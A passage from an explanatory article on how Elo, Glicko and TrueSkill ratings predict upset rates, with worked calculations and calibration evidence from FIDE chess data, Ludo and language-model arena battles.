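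The same thing could happen to AI agents in any game where good play leads to a draw, such as checkers, which always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. As the agents improve, they make fewer losing mistakes, and even a clearly better agent may seldom beat a weaker one. Their expected scores move towards 50% and the gaps between their Elo ratings shrink, even though upsets also become rarer.

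An Elo gap estimated from games with draws is a poor guide to a contest that cannot be drawn. Suppose the favourite wins 9% of games, draws 90% and loses 1%. Its expected score is 54%, which corresponds to a 28-point Elo gap and, in a game without draws, a 46% chance for the underdog. But the favourite wins nine of every ten games that have a winner, which corresponds to a 382-point gap and a 10% chance for the underdog. Even that 10% is only a rough estimate, because a game that must have a winner may require different skills or a different strategy. It is sounder to fit new ratings to results from the kind of contest being predicted.

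Ratings pooled across several games have the same problem. Plomecka and colleagues' overall leaderboard combines checkers, which can end in a draw, with Dark Hex, a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, in which one side must win. A rating gap on that leaderboard therefore mixes results from both kinds of game. Their separate ratings for each game are a better starting point for estimating an upset rate.

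Draws between language models can also mean something different from draws in chess. On arena sites, a user gives the same query to two anonymous models and picks the better answer or declares a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of these battles, 30% to 40% of which were draws. The gap between the models' ratings was almost unrelated to whether they drew, but battles over the easiest queries were 37% more likely to end in a draw, presumably because both models answered well.

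Neither Davidson's model nor Berg's regression fits this pattern, because both assume that draws become rarer as the gap grows. If 35% of battles were draws at every gap, the weaker model's expected score would be 17.5% even if it never won, so head-to-head results could never imply an Elo gap of more than about 270 points. For arena data, the observed draw rate for similar queries is a better choice than one calculated from the ratings.

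### Deciding whether a draw counts

Whether a draw counts as success for the underdog depends on its consequences. If a draw has the same consequences as a loss, as for a challenger who must win the last game to take a title, the right figure is the chance of winning, which is the expected score minus half the chance of a draw. If a draw has the same consequences as a win, as for a champion who keeps the title by drawing the last game, the right figure is the chance of not losing, which is the expected score plus half the chance of a draw. The expected score itself is the right figure only when a draw is worth half a win, as in a tournament table.

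With White's advantage included, a player rated 2400 who has White against one rated 2800 has a 4.0% chance of winning, an expected score of 10.9% and a 17.8% chance of avoiding defeat.

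## Fitting the ratings and allowing for their uncertainty

Every calculation so far assumes the rating gap is known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of games. On average, errors in the estimate make upsets look rarer than they are.

### Fitting a fixed set of agents

When agents don't change between games, an analyst can fit their ratings to all the results together. Suppose agents A, B and C play 200 games per pairing, with no draws and alternating first moves.

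| Pairing | Underdog's wins in 200 games | Fitted gap | Underdog's wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 182 | 52 |
| B against C | 50 | 182 | 52 |
| A against C | 24 | 363 | 22 |

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*. For any trial set of ratings, the chosen curve gives a probability to the result of each game. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the best-fitting ratings are the ones that make it as large as possible. In practice analysts maximise its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

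log-likelihood = sum over all games of ln(probability given to the actual winner)

With the logistic curve, the likelihood is highest when every agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so one way to find the ratings is to adjust them until these numbers match.

1. Give all three agents the same rating. Each then has a predicted total of 200 wins in 400 games.
2. Compare the predictions with the actual totals, which are 326 for A, 200 for B and 74 for C.
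3. Raise A's rating, lower C's, leave B's alone and recalculate the predictions.
4. Repeat until the predicted and actual totals match.

Szczecinski and Djebbi point out that the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so the fitted ratings don't depend on the starting ratings, apart from the arbitrary zero point of the scale. They also show that Elo's update rule is a shortened version of the same procedure. It takes one step after each game, based only on that game, so ratings keep fluctuating around the best fit even when the players' strengths don't change.

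The fit gives C an 11% chance of beating A, although C won 12% of their games. The estimate is lower because the fit also uses both agents' games against B, which on their own imply a gap of 382 points between A and C.

An analyst can estimate the precision of a rating gap by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing 200 games at random from each pairing's record, allowing repeats, and fitting the ratings again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form an approximate 95% interval. For A and C, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of 28 points and an interval of about 308 to 418 points, and the bootstrap should give nearly the same. C's chance of an upset could therefore be from 8% to 14%. The standard error would be 38 points with only the 200 direct games, so including the games against B improves the precision, provided that the A-to-B and B-to-C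 gaps add up to the A-to-C gap.

The bootstrap also assumes that the games are independent. If the agents played 20 games from each of ten starting positions, the analyst should resample positions, keeping each one's games together, because results from the same position tend to be alike.

### Perfect scores and zero upsets

Maximum likelihood cannot give a finite estimate of the rating gap between two agents if one wins every game. Suppose the favourite wins 50 games out of 50. On the logistic curve, the likelihood of that record is 61% at a gap of 800 points, 95% at 1,200 and 99.5% at 1,600, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the gap grows. A larger pool has the same problem if the agents divide into two groups and one group takes every point from the other.

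The bootstrap does not reveal this problem. Every sample drawn from a record of 50 wins and no losses also contains 50 wins, so the estimated rating gap is always infinite and its interval appears to have no width.

One solution is a *prior*, an assumption about the ratings made before seeing the results. The simplest version adds imaginary games to the record. Adding half a win for each side changes 50 to 0 into 50.5 to 0.5, which implies a gap of 802 points. Adding a full win for each side would imply 683 points, and adding a tenth of a win would imply 1,080. After a perfect score, the estimated gap depends mostly on the prior, so the analyst should report which prior was used.

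A better remedy, where possible, is to add intermediate opponents that sometimes beat the favourite and sometimes lose to the underdog. This also makes better use of a fixed number of games. Suppose the true gap is 800 points and the analyst can run 1,000 games. If the two agents play all of them against each other, the standard error is about 56 points. If each agent instead plays 500 games against an agent rated halfway between them, it falls to 38. More intermediates would not help at this gap. With three, evenly spaced, the standard error rises to 51, because each of the four pairings gets only 250 games and the errors accumulate.

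At a gap of 1,200 points, 1,000 direct games have a 37% chance of producing no upset. With two evenly spaced intermediate opponents, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 57 points. These figures assume the logistic curve and additivity, so using intermediate opponents reduces the sampling error but makes the estimate depend more on the model.

Without either assumption, a record of zero upsets still gives an upper limit on the upset rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent games is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3,

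upper 95% bound ≈ 3/n

Fifty games without an upset are consistent with an upset rate of up to about 6%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n if there is one upset in n games, and to about 6.3/n if there are two. On the logistic curve, 300 straight wins imply a rating gap of at least about 800 points but set no upper limit on it.

The bound also helps in planning a test. An analyst who wants to show that upsets are rarer than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 games without one. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, the favourite has only a 37% chance of getting through those games unbeaten.

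The games must also differ from one another. Two deterministic programs that start from the same position will play the same moves every time, so 300 wins are no better evidence than one.

### Glicko's rating deviation

An analyst with the full record of games can use bootstrap intervals, but online game sites have too many players to refit every rating after each round. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, presented a simple way to update ratings without repeated fitting for large pools of players whose abilities may change over time. This method became the Glicko system, which gives each player a rating and a *rating deviation* (RD), the standard deviation of the error in the rating. A player rated 1500 with an RD of 50 has a 95% chance of having a true strength between about 1402 and 1598.

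In an example on Lichess, a player who has just returned to tournaments after many years beats an opponent who plays every weekend. Under the American federation's version of Elo, the win might move both ratings by 16 points. But the returning player's old rating is much less reliable, so it should move further. Glicko changes a rating more when its RD is high and less when the opponent's RD is high.

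Game results reduce a player's rating deviation (RD), but games between mismatched players reduce it slowly. Under Glicko's formula, 100 games against equally strong opponents with accurate ratings cut a newcomer's RD from 350 to about 35. If the opponents are 800 points stronger or weaker, it falls only to about 157, because the results are nearly certain beforehand.

The RD grows again when a player is inactive. After each rating period,

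new RD = √(RD² + c²)

with a maximum of 350, the value for an unrated player. The constant c sets how quickly old information goes out of date. If an RD of 50 should take 100 periods to return to 350, c must be about 35, and ten missed periods raise the RD from 50 to 120. Growth can be much slower. In a worked example by Glickman, in *GLICKO-BOOST*, an extended version of Glicko that he entered in a chess prediction contest, RDs typically rise by two or three points a month.

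For an AI agent that does not change, c should be zero, since a model's skill doesn't decline when it is unused. If the provider may have updated the model without changing its name, the old rating needs a larger RD.

### What Glicko-2 adds

Glicko uses the same c for everyone, which works poorly for a player who suddenly improves. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, identified this problem in models that assume a fixed variance for changes in strength. His Glicko-2 system replaces c with a third number for each player, the *volatility*. It is high for players whose results suggest abrupt changes in strength and low for players who perform consistently.

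A typical starting volatility of 0.06 equals about 10 rating points per period, which raises an RD of 50 only to 51. A volatility of 0.3 would raise the same RD to 72. When results repeatedly disagree with a rating, Glicko-2 increases the volatility, and with it the RD, so the rating can move faster.

Volatility affects a prediction only through the RD. It measures how much a player's underlying strength changes between rating periods, not how much their play varies from game to game. An agent that alternates between brilliant and terrible games may have a steady average strength. Glicko-2 has no separate parameter for such erratic play, which can make upsets several times more common at large rating gaps.

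Evidence on whether tracking uncertainty improves predictions is mixed. Hua and colleagues describe a 2021 study of men's tennis by Ingram, in which Glicko did no better than standard Elo and slightly worse than a version with constant variances. Their own method of updating each player's variance significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement was no longer significant once the model included the type of court. Accuracy is a weak test of estimated upset rates, because it measures only how often the predicted winner wins. Allowing for uncertainty moves the underdog's chance towards 50% but not past it, so it could greatly improve the estimated upset rate without changing any predicted winner.

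### How uncertainty raises the upset rate

Suppose an estimated rating gap is equally likely to be too large or too small by the same amount. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so at large gaps the weaker agent's chance of winning rises more if the true gap is smaller than it falls if the true gap is larger. The chance of an upset, averaged over both possibilities, is therefore higher than the chance at the estimated gap.

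*Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018), a post on the computer science blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, uses this argument to show that rating formulas overrate the favourite. It cites Glickman's guide to chess ratings, in which favourites with a 200-point advantage scored about 72%, compared with the 76% the formula predicts. Glickman explains that the formula would be right if we knew both players' strengths perfectly, and that 50% would be the only sensible forecast if we knew nothing about them. Real ratings fall between these two extremes.

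Averaging the curve over the full uncertainty gives the correct forecast. The averaged curve stays overconfident only if the averaging leaves out some of the error, so the post's further claim that even an averaged curve would remain overconfident does not follow.

Glicko approximates the average by shrinking the rating gap. The shrinkage factor is

g(RD) = 1/√(1 + 3q²RD²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576

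The logistic curve corresponds to a random difference in performance with a standard deviation of π/(q√3), or about 315 points. Rating error adds to that spread. The factor g is the original standard deviation divided by the new, larger one, so Glicko replaces the averaged curve with a logistic curve of the same variance.

To predict a game, Glickman combines both players' deviations:

underdog's expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(g(s) × D/400)), with s = √(RD₁² + RD₂²)

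Suppose the gap is 800 points and each player has an RD of 100.

1. The combined deviation s is √(100² + 100²), or 141 points.
2. The factor g(141) is 0.912.
3. The effective gap is 0.912 × 800, or 730 points.
4. The underdog's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(730/400)), or 1.5%.

If two players' ratings are known exactly and differ by 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1.0%. If each rating instead has a rating deviation (RD) of 200, the effective gap shrinks to 595 points and the expected score rises to 3.1%. In a game without draws, the expected score is the probability of an upset, so this uncertainty roughly triples the predicted upset rate.

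These figures average over many possible true rating gaps, but any two agents have only one, so their long-run upset rate could be quite different from the average. With an RD of 100 for each agent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 523 to 1,077 points, which corresponds to upset rates from 4.7% down to 0.2%.

When the same two agents play repeatedly, every game shares the same error in the estimated rating gap. With an RD of 100 on each side, the chance of at least one upset in 100 games is about 62%, almost the same as with exact ratings. Treating the games as independent chances at the average rate would give about 75%, which is too high because the shared error makes upsets cluster. If the true gap is smaller than estimated, several upsets are likely in the same 100 games.

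### Glicko's formula at very large gaps

Glickman reports that his formula was reasonably accurate in simulations. One can check it by directly averaging the logistic curve over normally distributed rating errors.

| Rating gap | Exact ratings | RD 100 each, direct average | RD 100 each, Glicko | RD 200 each, direct average | RD 200 each, Glicko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 11.3% | 10.9% | 16.6% | 15.3% |
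| 800 | 0.99% | 1.36% | 1.48% | 2.99% | 3.15% |
| 1,200 | 0.100% | 0.139% | 0.183% | 0.361% | 0.582% |
| 2,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0014% | 0.0027% | 0.0038% | 0.0190% |

Glicko's formula slightly understates the chance of an upset at a rating gap of 400 points and slightly overstates it at 800. At a gap of 2,000 points, it gives about twice the correct average chance when each agent's rating deviation (RD) is 100, and about five times the correct average when each RD is 200.

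The reason is that Glicko changes the slope of the tail. The direct calculation mainly changes its height. Far out, the underdog's chance on the logistic curve is close to e^(−qD). Adding a normal error with standard deviation s to the gap and averaging gives

average chance ≈ e^(−qD) × e^(q²s²/2)

The second factor is 1.39 when each RD is 100 and 3.76 when each is 200, whatever the value of D. At 2,000 points the plain logistic curve gives 1 in 100,000, so the averages are about 1.39 and 3.76 in 100,000, as in the table. Because the factor is constant, the average chance still falls tenfold for every additional 400 points. Under Glicko's formula, the chance falls tenfold every 400/g points, which is 538 points when each RD is 200. The ratio of Glicko's answer to the average therefore keeps growing as D increases.

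The approximation works only when the gap is much larger than qs². When each RD is 200, qs² is about 460 points, and at a gap of 800 the approximation gives 3.8%, while the direct average is 3.0%. For gaps beyond about 1,000 points, a direct average is safer than either shortcut. To compute it, an analyst can draw several thousand pairs of ratings from their error distributions, calculate the upset probability for each pair and average the probabilities. Averaging the gaps before converting to a probability would bring back the original error.

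A direct average also depends on how the errors are distributed. When the estimated gap is 2,000 points and each RD is 200, most of the average comes from cases in which the true gap is around 1,540 points. If large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, for example because an agent once played with a faulty setup, the average could be much higher.

### TrueSkill and the normal curve

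TrueSkill is the normal-curve counterpart of Glicko. It also gives each player an estimated skill and a standard deviation, and it extends to games between teams or among many players. Since the sum of normal errors is itself normal, it needs no approximate factor like g:

underdog's chance = Φ(−D/√(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here β is the standard deviation of a player's performance in a single game, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties in the two skill estimates. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) prints a version that uses one player's uncertainty twice, which is correct only if the two uncertainties are equal.

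With β at 200 points, an underdog rated 800 points lower has a 0.23% chance of winning if the ratings are exact, 0.57% if each rating has an error of 100 points, and 2.3% if each has an error of 200. Errors of 200 points therefore raise the chance about tenfold, whereas they only triple it on the logistic curve. Rating error matters more in the first case because the tail is very thin when the ratings are exact.

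The choice of curve matters less when the ratings are imprecise. At a gap of 800 points with exact ratings, the logistic curve predicts 4.2 times as many upsets as the normal curve. With errors of 200 points in each rating, it predicts only 1.3 times as many. The difference becomes large again at larger gaps or with more precise ratings.

### Regression to the mean

The averages above assume that the true gap is equally likely to be above or below the estimate. For ratings fitted by maximum likelihood, this is usually wrong when the estimated gap is large. Agents at the top and bottom of a list are probably there partly because of good and bad luck respectively, so their true strengths are likely to be closer together than their ratings.

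Suppose ten agents are equally strong and each rating has a standard error of 50 points, roughly what 50 games per agent would give. The highest and lowest ratings will differ by about 154 points on average. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the lowest-rated agent a 29% chance of beating the highest-rated one, although its true chance is 50%.

When agents' true ratings differ, only part of the gap between their fitted ratings is luck. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points and the errors have one of 100, the fitted ratings have a variance of 200² + 100² = 50,000. True differences account for 40,000 of that, or 80%, so two agents with fitted ratings 400 points apart have true ratings about 320 points apart on average.

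The plain formula gives the underdog a 9.1% chance of winning when the rating gap is 400 points. Averaging over the rating errors without shrinking the gap raises this to 11.3%. Shrinking the gap to 320 points and then averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives 15.8%, which is the right answer under these assumptions.

Whether an analyst needs to shrink the gap depends on how the ratings were made. Glicko starts newcomers at a typical rating and moves them only as far as their results justify, so its ratings already include some shrinkage. Maximum likelihood does not shrink ratings unless the analyst adds a prior. If a pool contains several generations of AI agents, a prior centred on the average of all generations would pull the newest model towards that average and make the gap too small. The average of models from the same generation is a better centre.

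Maitra and colleagues studied two datasets that illustrate the effect. They rated players of a two-player version of the board game Ludo and measured how strongly the rating gap before each game predicted the winner. Among about 321,000 people who played 4.6 million games, the log-odds of winning rose by 0.0046 per rating point, only about 80% of the 0.00576 that the Elo formula assumes. Among seven bots that played 184,000 simulated games, the slope was 0.0056, or 97% of the assumed value.

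The people averaged about 29 games each and the bots more than 50,000, so noisier human ratings are a plausible reason for the difference, though probably not the only one. Maitra and colleagues also point out that the game was new, that some newcomers had already learned to play elsewhere and that people play less consistently than bots. The data provide little evidence about large rating gaps, since only five of the human games had a gap above 500 points.

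In ChessBase's *The Sonas Rating Formula*, Sonas similarly suspects that uncertainty in the ratings is why a straight line fitted real chess results better than Elo's theoretical curve when players were within 350 points of each other. Szczecinski shows mathematically that, in general, the best scale for ranking players is not the best one for predicting their games, because estimated ratings contain noise. He gives formulas for correcting the scale and a way to estimate the correction from data.

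A single correction to the rating gaps in a whole pool, such as the factor of five-sixths that Sonas proposed for human chess, is right only on average. The gap between two agents with thousands of games each needs almost no correction, while a gap based on a few dozen games may need to be reduced by much more than a sixth.

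## Checking predicted upset rates against human games

Chess provides the largest human test of these predictions because FIDE keeps player ratings and the results of millions of games. Underdogs have scored more points than the Elo formula predicts. The error was small among masters and large among weaker players, and it grew for more than a decade until FIDE adjusted its ratings in 2024.

### How the check works

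To test calibration by rating gap, an analyst takes the following steps.

1. Sort the games into bands according to the players' rating gap before each game.
2. Calculate the favourites' average score in each band.
3. Average the formula's predictions over the same games. In a wide band this average can differ from the prediction at the midpoint, because the curve bends.
4. Attach an interval. If the favourites averaged a score of s over n games, the standard error is at most √(s(1 − s)/n). Draws make it smaller, because half points vary less than wins and losses.

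In Sonas's study of games from 2007 to 2010, favourites rated exactly 400 points higher scored 88.2% of the points in 836 games. The standard error is at most 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 86.0% to 90.4%. The 90.9% predicted by the Elo formula is just above this interval, and the 92% in FIDE's table is well above it.

The same players appear in many games, so the results are not fully independent and the true interval is somewhat wider. Large gaps are still hard to check, because measuring an underdog's score of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 games. Wider bands contain more games but mix contests with very different chances. For example, the formula gives the underdog 1.7% at a gap of 700 points and 0.6% at 900.

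### Sonas's 1.54 million games

This kind of check became possible for the whole FIDE pool only after rule changes in 2006 and 2008. Before then, tournament directors sent FIDE each player's total score, not the result of each game. Sonas plotted the new data and found that favourites scored less than expected through the middle of the range of rating differences. Favourites rated 240 points above their opponents had an expected score of 80% but scored about 76%.

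He concluded that the ratings were too spread out. A player rated 600 points above the average was really about 500 points stronger, and the same six-to-five ratio held for smaller gaps. He wrote that the logistic curve matched the results once he multiplied every rating gap by five sixths and ignored FIDE's 400-point rule.

The next table tests this conclusion at five gaps, and tries the normal curve with the same correction.

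| Rating gap | Games | Favourites' actual score | Elo formula | Logistic curve, 5/6 of the gap | Normal curve, 5/6 of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4,642 | about 70% | 73.8% | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| 240 | 3,180 | about 76% | 79.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 836 | 88.2% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| 682 | 60 | 96.7% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 700 | 53 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 98.0% |

The correction clearly improves the predictions at 180 and 240 points, and both curves then fit equally well. At 400 points, both curves fall inside the interval. The last two rows contain too few games to reject any of the three predictions.

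Sonas grouped the games into bands 10 points wide to show the results at large rating gaps more clearly. Favourites 700 to 900 points ahead typically scored between 98% and 100%. With the five-sixths correction, the logistic curve predicts 96.6% at 700 points and 98.7% at 900, while the normal curve predicts 98.0% and 99.6%. The study therefore supports the correction more strongly than it supports the logistic curve at large gaps.

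Sonas saw no sign that favourites' scores level off below 98%, but he thought 99% might be the most a player could expect with a rating advantage of more than 800 points. That would put a floor of 1% under the weaker player's expected score, but this 1% could come entirely from draws, so it would not imply a minimum upset rate.

### The error depends on the players' level

A single correction for all players hides large differences between them. In 1999, Glickman and Jones estimated how much to multiply a rating gap by before putting it into the Elo formula. *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900* (Bendre, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best multiplier was below 1 in every group of players, with 0.59 for those rated 1400 to 1600 and 0.95 for those rated 2200 to 2700.

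The 2022 Chess Olympiad in Chennai allowed a similar test on players of widely varying strength. All the games took place within a few days, so the players had little time to improve. *Evaluation of the Elo Rating System* (Ostasiewicz, 2024) fitted a logistic curve to the results and found that the log-odds of scoring rose by 0.00449 per rating point, compared with the 0.00576 assumed by the Elo formula. The ratio gives a multiplier of 0.78, equivalent to replacing the 400 in the formula with 512.

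Her results also varied with the players' level. The usual Elo scale factor of 400 fit players rated around 2400, but the best value for players rated around 1800 was about 800. A 400-point favourite at the lower level therefore scored about 76%, compared with the 91% predicted using the usual factor.

Sonas (2024) re-examined the question in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, using five more years of FIDE games. He found that among players rated 1000 to 2000, real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the differences in their published ratings.

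| Source of the estimate | Players | Multiply the gap by | Underdog's expected score at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo formula | all | 1.00 | 9.1% |
| Glickman and Jones | rated 2200 to 2700 | 0.95 | 10.1% |
| Sonas, 2007 to 2010 | all FIDE games | 0.83 | 12.8% |
| Ostasiewicz | whole Olympiad | 0.78 | 14.2% |
| Sonas, five years to 2023 | rated 1000 to 2000 | 0.60 | 20.1% |
| Glickman and Jones | rated 1400 to 1600 | 0.59 | 20.4% |
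| Ostasiewicz | rated around 1800 | 0.50 | 24.0% |

The formula could therefore have underestimated the weaker player's score by half or more for two club players 400 points apart, but by much less for two masters.

Berg studied only players rated 2000 or above and also found that underdogs scored more than predicted. He subtracted White's predicted score from the actual score in each of his 2.1 million games, then fitted a linear model relating this error to White's rating and the rating gap. On average, White scored 4.1 percentage points more than predicted. This excess disappeared when White was rated 417 points above Black, so the underdog had gained about four percentage points from the gap alone, which is equivalent to multiplying the gap by about 0.8.

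Berg's example pairs a player rated 2400, with White, against Magnus Carlsen at 2872. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 6.2%. The regression adds nine percentage points, raising it to about 15%, which is what the formula would give a player rated 2573. Nearly half of the increase comes from having White. Berg cautions that Carlsen's rating is at the extreme end of the data.

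The straight line cannot hold at still larger gaps. Extended to 800 points, it would give the underdog an expected score of about 9%, compared with the formula's 1.0%, but Sonas's underdogs scored at most about 2% at such gaps. A correction that multiplies the gap is safer for extrapolation because the underdog's expected score still falls towards zero as the gap grows.

### How the error grew

The five-sixths correction was out of date by the late 2010s. Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, sorted games from 2017 to 2019 by the ratings of both players. Players rated 1900 to 1999 played 22,150 games against opponents rated 1400 to 1499 and scored 86.6%, although FIDE's rules gave them an expected score of 92%.

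His scores for this group of favourites extend to unusually large gaps. Putting each score back into the logistic curve gives the actual size of the gap.

| Approximate rating gap | Favourites' score | Gap implied by the logistic curve | Implied gap as a share of the published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 68.3% | 133 | 67% |
| 400 | 81.5% | 258 | 64% |
| 500 | 86.6% | 324 | 65% |
| 800 | 96% | 552 | 69% |
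| 900 | 97% | 604 | 67% |

The share stays near two thirds up to 900 points, as expected if the logistic curve has the right shape and the ratings are uniformly stretched. On the normal curve, it would fall from 67% to 59%. This is some of the best evidence from chess for the logistic tail, but it is not decisive, because Sonas required only 500 games in each pairing of rating groups. With 500 games, the 95% interval for a score of 96% would run from about 94% to 98%, and the normal curve with a constant correction would also fit.

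The practical error was large under either curve. Underdogs rated 900 points below their opponents scored about 3% of the possible points, roughly five times the 0.56% the uncorrected formula predicts.

In the five years to 2023, favourites rated 200 points higher scored 68% across the whole FIDE pool, compared with an expected 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against those rated near 1400, compared with 8% in FIDE's table. Sonas compared successive periods and found that the curve of actual scores had steadily flattened.

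Sonas pointed out in 2020 that changing FIDE's table of expected scores would not solve the problem. Elo ratings depend on those scores, so if FIDE lowered them for favourites, the favourites would gain points until the ratings were stretched again. Sonas therefore proposed adjusting the ratings and changing the calculation that had distorted them.

### The 2024 compression

FIDE adopted the plan on 1 March 2024. According to FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024), every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase, and 1400 became the lowest possible rating. The increase was 40% of the player's distance below 2000:

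new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

A player rated 1000 moved to 1400 and one rated 1500 moved to 1700, so the gap between them shrank from 500 points to 300. The Chess.com article *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that the change affected about 350,000 players, or up to 85% of all players. Nearly 70,000 kept their old ratings.

After the correction, two players formerly rated 1000 and 1400 are 240 points apart, and the formula gives the weaker one an expected score of 20.1%. Weaker players in such pairings had scored 19%. The correction was therefore about the right size for the games Sonas used to choose it, but this is not an independent test.

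Milvang expected the compression to bring actual scores back into line with FIDE's table, but nobody appears to have published a check of this by rating gap using games played since then. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, a player writing as vladchess (2025) found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. This does not show that the gaps are stretching again, because about 3,500 newcomers joined each month, and those with low ratings would pull the average down even if every rating were accurate.

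An estimate based on FIDE ratings should therefore state when the ratings were published. For ratings from before March 2024, the gap between two players below 2000 needs to be multiplied by about 0.6. Applying the same correction to newer ratings would shrink the gap a second time.

### Outright upsets

Most of these studies count points, but Milvang lists White's wins, Black's wins and the total number of games at each rating gap, so his data can be used to count wins as well. He rescaled older ratings below 2000 to resemble those on the compressed list. The next table combines his counts for both colours, for pairs whose ratings averaged about 2000.

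| Rating gap | Games | Underdog won | Drawn | Underdog's score | Elo formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85,124 | 20.8% | 32.1% | 36.8% | 36.0% |
| 200 | 57,152 | 13.9% | 23.4% | 25.6% | 24.0% |
| 300 | 25,791 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 15.1% |
| 400 | 11,183 | 4.8% | 11.1% | 10.4% | 9.1% |

The rescaling removed most of the error in the expected scores. Underdogs still scored slightly better than predicted, and at a 400-point rating gap the difference is too large to be due to chance. But they won only 4.8% of games outright at that gap, about half the formula's 9.1%.

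These counts also test the methods for separating wins from draws. Equally rated players in this group drew 37% of their games. Given that draw rate and the underdog's actual score of 10.4% at a 400-point gap, Davidson's model predicts that the underdog wins only 2.3% of games. The underdog actually won 4.8%. Berg's regression predicts draws in 10.9% of games at that gap, and subtracting half of that from the underdog's score leaves a win rate of 4.9%. The regression is much more accurate here, although Berg fitted it to ratings that had not been rescaled.

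Ostasiewicz's Olympiad data point to a similar upset rate. Her model for wins gives a player rated 1800 an 8.8% chance with White and a 5.9% chance with Black of beating a player rated 2200, or 7.4% on average. The compression would have raised the weaker player's rating to 1880 and reduced the gap from 400 points to 320. The 7.4% average falls between the win rates of Milvang's underdogs at similar gaps, which were 8.7% at 300 points and 6.8% at 350.

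A game without draws gives a more direct measurement of upset rates. In the two-player Ludo games that Maitra and colleagues analysed, a model that almost always picked the higher-rated player was right in 66% of 1.24 million games with rating gaps of 100 to 200 points. Underdogs therefore won about 34% of these games, while the Elo formula predicts 30% for a 150-point gap. In another 329,000 games with gaps of 200 to 500 points, underdogs won about 25%, while the formula predicts at most 24%, at a gap of 200 points.

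### Why underdogs did better than predicted

Chess players most often blame underrated children for unexpectedly frequent upsets. Viswanath (2016), in *Elo Rating System*, used a large commercial database of games to compare juniors with adults born in the 1970s. Juniors scored about ten percentage points more than expected as underdogs. Adults rated below 2000 scored close to expectation as underdogs, but they also scored below expectation as favourites. This could happen if many of their weaker opponents were improving juniors. Viswanath had not yet separated games between juniors from games between juniors and adults, so he could not confirm this explanation.

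Improvement is only part of the cause, because many newcomers were underrated from the start. Sonas looked at players who received their first rating between 2010 and 2013. Those who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 rating points in their next 15 games, so they were scoring about 0.05 points per game above expectation. Those who started above 2000 tended to lose rating points. He concluded that FIDE's formula for first ratings set low ratings too low and high ratings too high. Each underrated newcomer then took rating points from established players, who became slightly underrated and in turn took points from others.

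Elo's usual self-correction failed because underrated newcomers kept joining the pool, adding new errors faster than the update rule could remove them. The number of juniors was growing, while the number of players rated 2200 or above stayed between about 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010 to 2024.

Random error in the ratings must also contribute, through regression to the mean, but for established players it is too small to explain much. With K at 20, evenly matched opponents and no draws, a settled player's Elo rating fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of about 42 points. If published ratings have a standard deviation of 250 points, true gaps would average only about 3% smaller than published ones. For true gaps to average 60% of published ones, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 158 points. Errors that large are plausible for newcomers and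 players who are improving quickly, but not for adults who play regularly.

The 400-point rule looks like a minor cause of the stretched ratings, though a reader of Sonas's 2011 article suggested it might be the only one. Under the rule, a heavy favourite who scores more than 92% gains points without being any stronger than their rating. But with the five-sixths correction, favourites reach 92% only at a gap of about 510 points, and below that the rule does not inflate their ratings. FIDE restricted the rule from 2022 until early 2024, yet Sonas found the ratings more stretched in 2021 to 2023 than before. The pandemic complicates this comparison, because Sonas thinks it made the stretching worse.

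Overconfidence could matter too. In games with a rating gap above 600 points, Ostasiewicz found that underdogs did better than even her corrected formula predicted. She suggests that strong players don't take far weaker opponents seriously, but notes that the evidence comes from few games. A floor, or poorly measured ratings among players from small chess nations, would produce the same pattern.

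Finally, players partly choose their opponents. Sonas calculated that a player rated 1950 with a K-factor of 20 could expect to gain about 9 points from ten games against opponents rated 200 points higher, and to lose about 12 from ten against opponents rated 200 points lower. If improving players enter stronger tournaments, the underdogs in the records will be better than their ratings suggest. None of these studies measured this effect. The apparent shape of the curve can also depend on which games are analysed. When Sonas kept only games in which both players were rated 2200 or above, less than a fifth of his data, the scores followed a straight line.

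The best-supported explanation for human favourites doing worse than predicted is that some newcomers are underrated and some ratings are out of date. Neither applies to an AI agent that stays fixed and has played many games. Among chess engines, Berg found the opposite error, with favourites doing better than predicted. Analysts should therefore not apply the human corrections of 0.6 or five sixths to AI agents. They can instead estimate a multiplier for each pool from that pool's results, as Ostasiewicz did for the Olympiad.

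## Checking predicted upset rates against games between AI agents

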